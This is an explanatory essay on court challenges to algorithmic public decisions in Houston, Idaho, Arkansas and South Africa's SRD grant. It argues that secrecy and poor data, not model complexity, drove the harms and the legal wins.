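The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a private company to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company calculated the scores from pupils' test results and kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district did not verify the scores either. Correcting one teacher's score could also have changed others'. The judge rejected the separate claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. In a settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while nobody could verify them, and paid $237,000 in legal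 costs.

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities sued after the state cut their care budgets. The state at first refused to reveal its formula, which it called a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the cuts, because the state's letters did not adequately explain them. Once the formula was public, the claimants' lawyers examined how the state had built it and reported that the state had discarded about two thirds of its records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a judge found the formula arbitrary and unconstitutional. The state later agreed to replace it.

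In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses to set the hours of home care for disabled people. Many people lost hours. The litigation revealed that the software failed to take proper account of diabetes and cerebral palsy. These mistakes were serious, but the claimants won because the agency had not properly informed and consulted the public before adopting the system, which a state judge banned in 2018.

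The South African case concerns far more people. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults with almost no income. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) reports a monthly payment of 370 rand and an income limit of 624 rand. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains on allAfrica that an automated system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. In many cases the rules treated its decision as final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

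Gaffley describes two faults that fit the framework of Freiesleben and colleagues. The databases were out of date and probably wrongly recorded unemployed people as employed. The system could also treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The deposit was real, so the applicant needed overruling evidence to show it was not income.

The appeal process was poorly suited to either problem. Briefly News' *SASSA SRD Grant Declined?* describes a tribunal that consults the agency's records, bank checks and income databases. An applicant must appeal separately for each refused month. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports the challengers' claim that database errors wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33 per cent and that the tribunal rejected 99 per cent of appeals. If a third of refusals were wrong and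 the people who appealed were typical of those refused, about 33 of every 100 appeals should have succeeded, but only one did. These figures come from one side of the dispute, but a tribunal that consults the same faulty data is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the challengers. According to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), the court found the online-only applications, bank verification and database checks unlawful. It also found that the government had used these barriers to exclude eligible people and stay within its budget. An authority with that aim would not change a decision just because an applicant proved it was wrong.

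The government appealed, so the orders have not yet changed the system. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. In late November the court had still not ruled.

| Case | What won | What the challengers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, teachers' scores | Nobody could check a score | A settlement: no dismissals based on scores that nobody can verify |
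| Idaho, care budgets | Inadequate letters; an arbitrary formula built on poor data | A halt to cuts, disclosure of the formula and an agreement to replace it |
| Arkansas, hours of care | Lack of proper public consultation | A ban on the system |
| South Africa, relief grant | Unlawful barriers and checks that excluded eligible people | Orders to allow applications in person and to raise the grant and income limit over time, all under appeal |

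None of these challengers depended on LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual explanation. The systems were formulas, statistical scores and database checks, and secrecy or bad data did more harm than complicated mathematics. The challengers also did not have to prove that the system had decided any particular person's case wrongly, and in Houston it was enough at that stage that nobody could tell whether it had.

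A win on procedural grounds may not last, however. The Arkansas ruling left the state free to adopt a similar algorithm after a proper consultation, and it did not decide how many hours of care anyone needed. The Idaho court went further and found fault with the formula itself. The claimants could prove that fault only after the state disclosed how it had built the formula.
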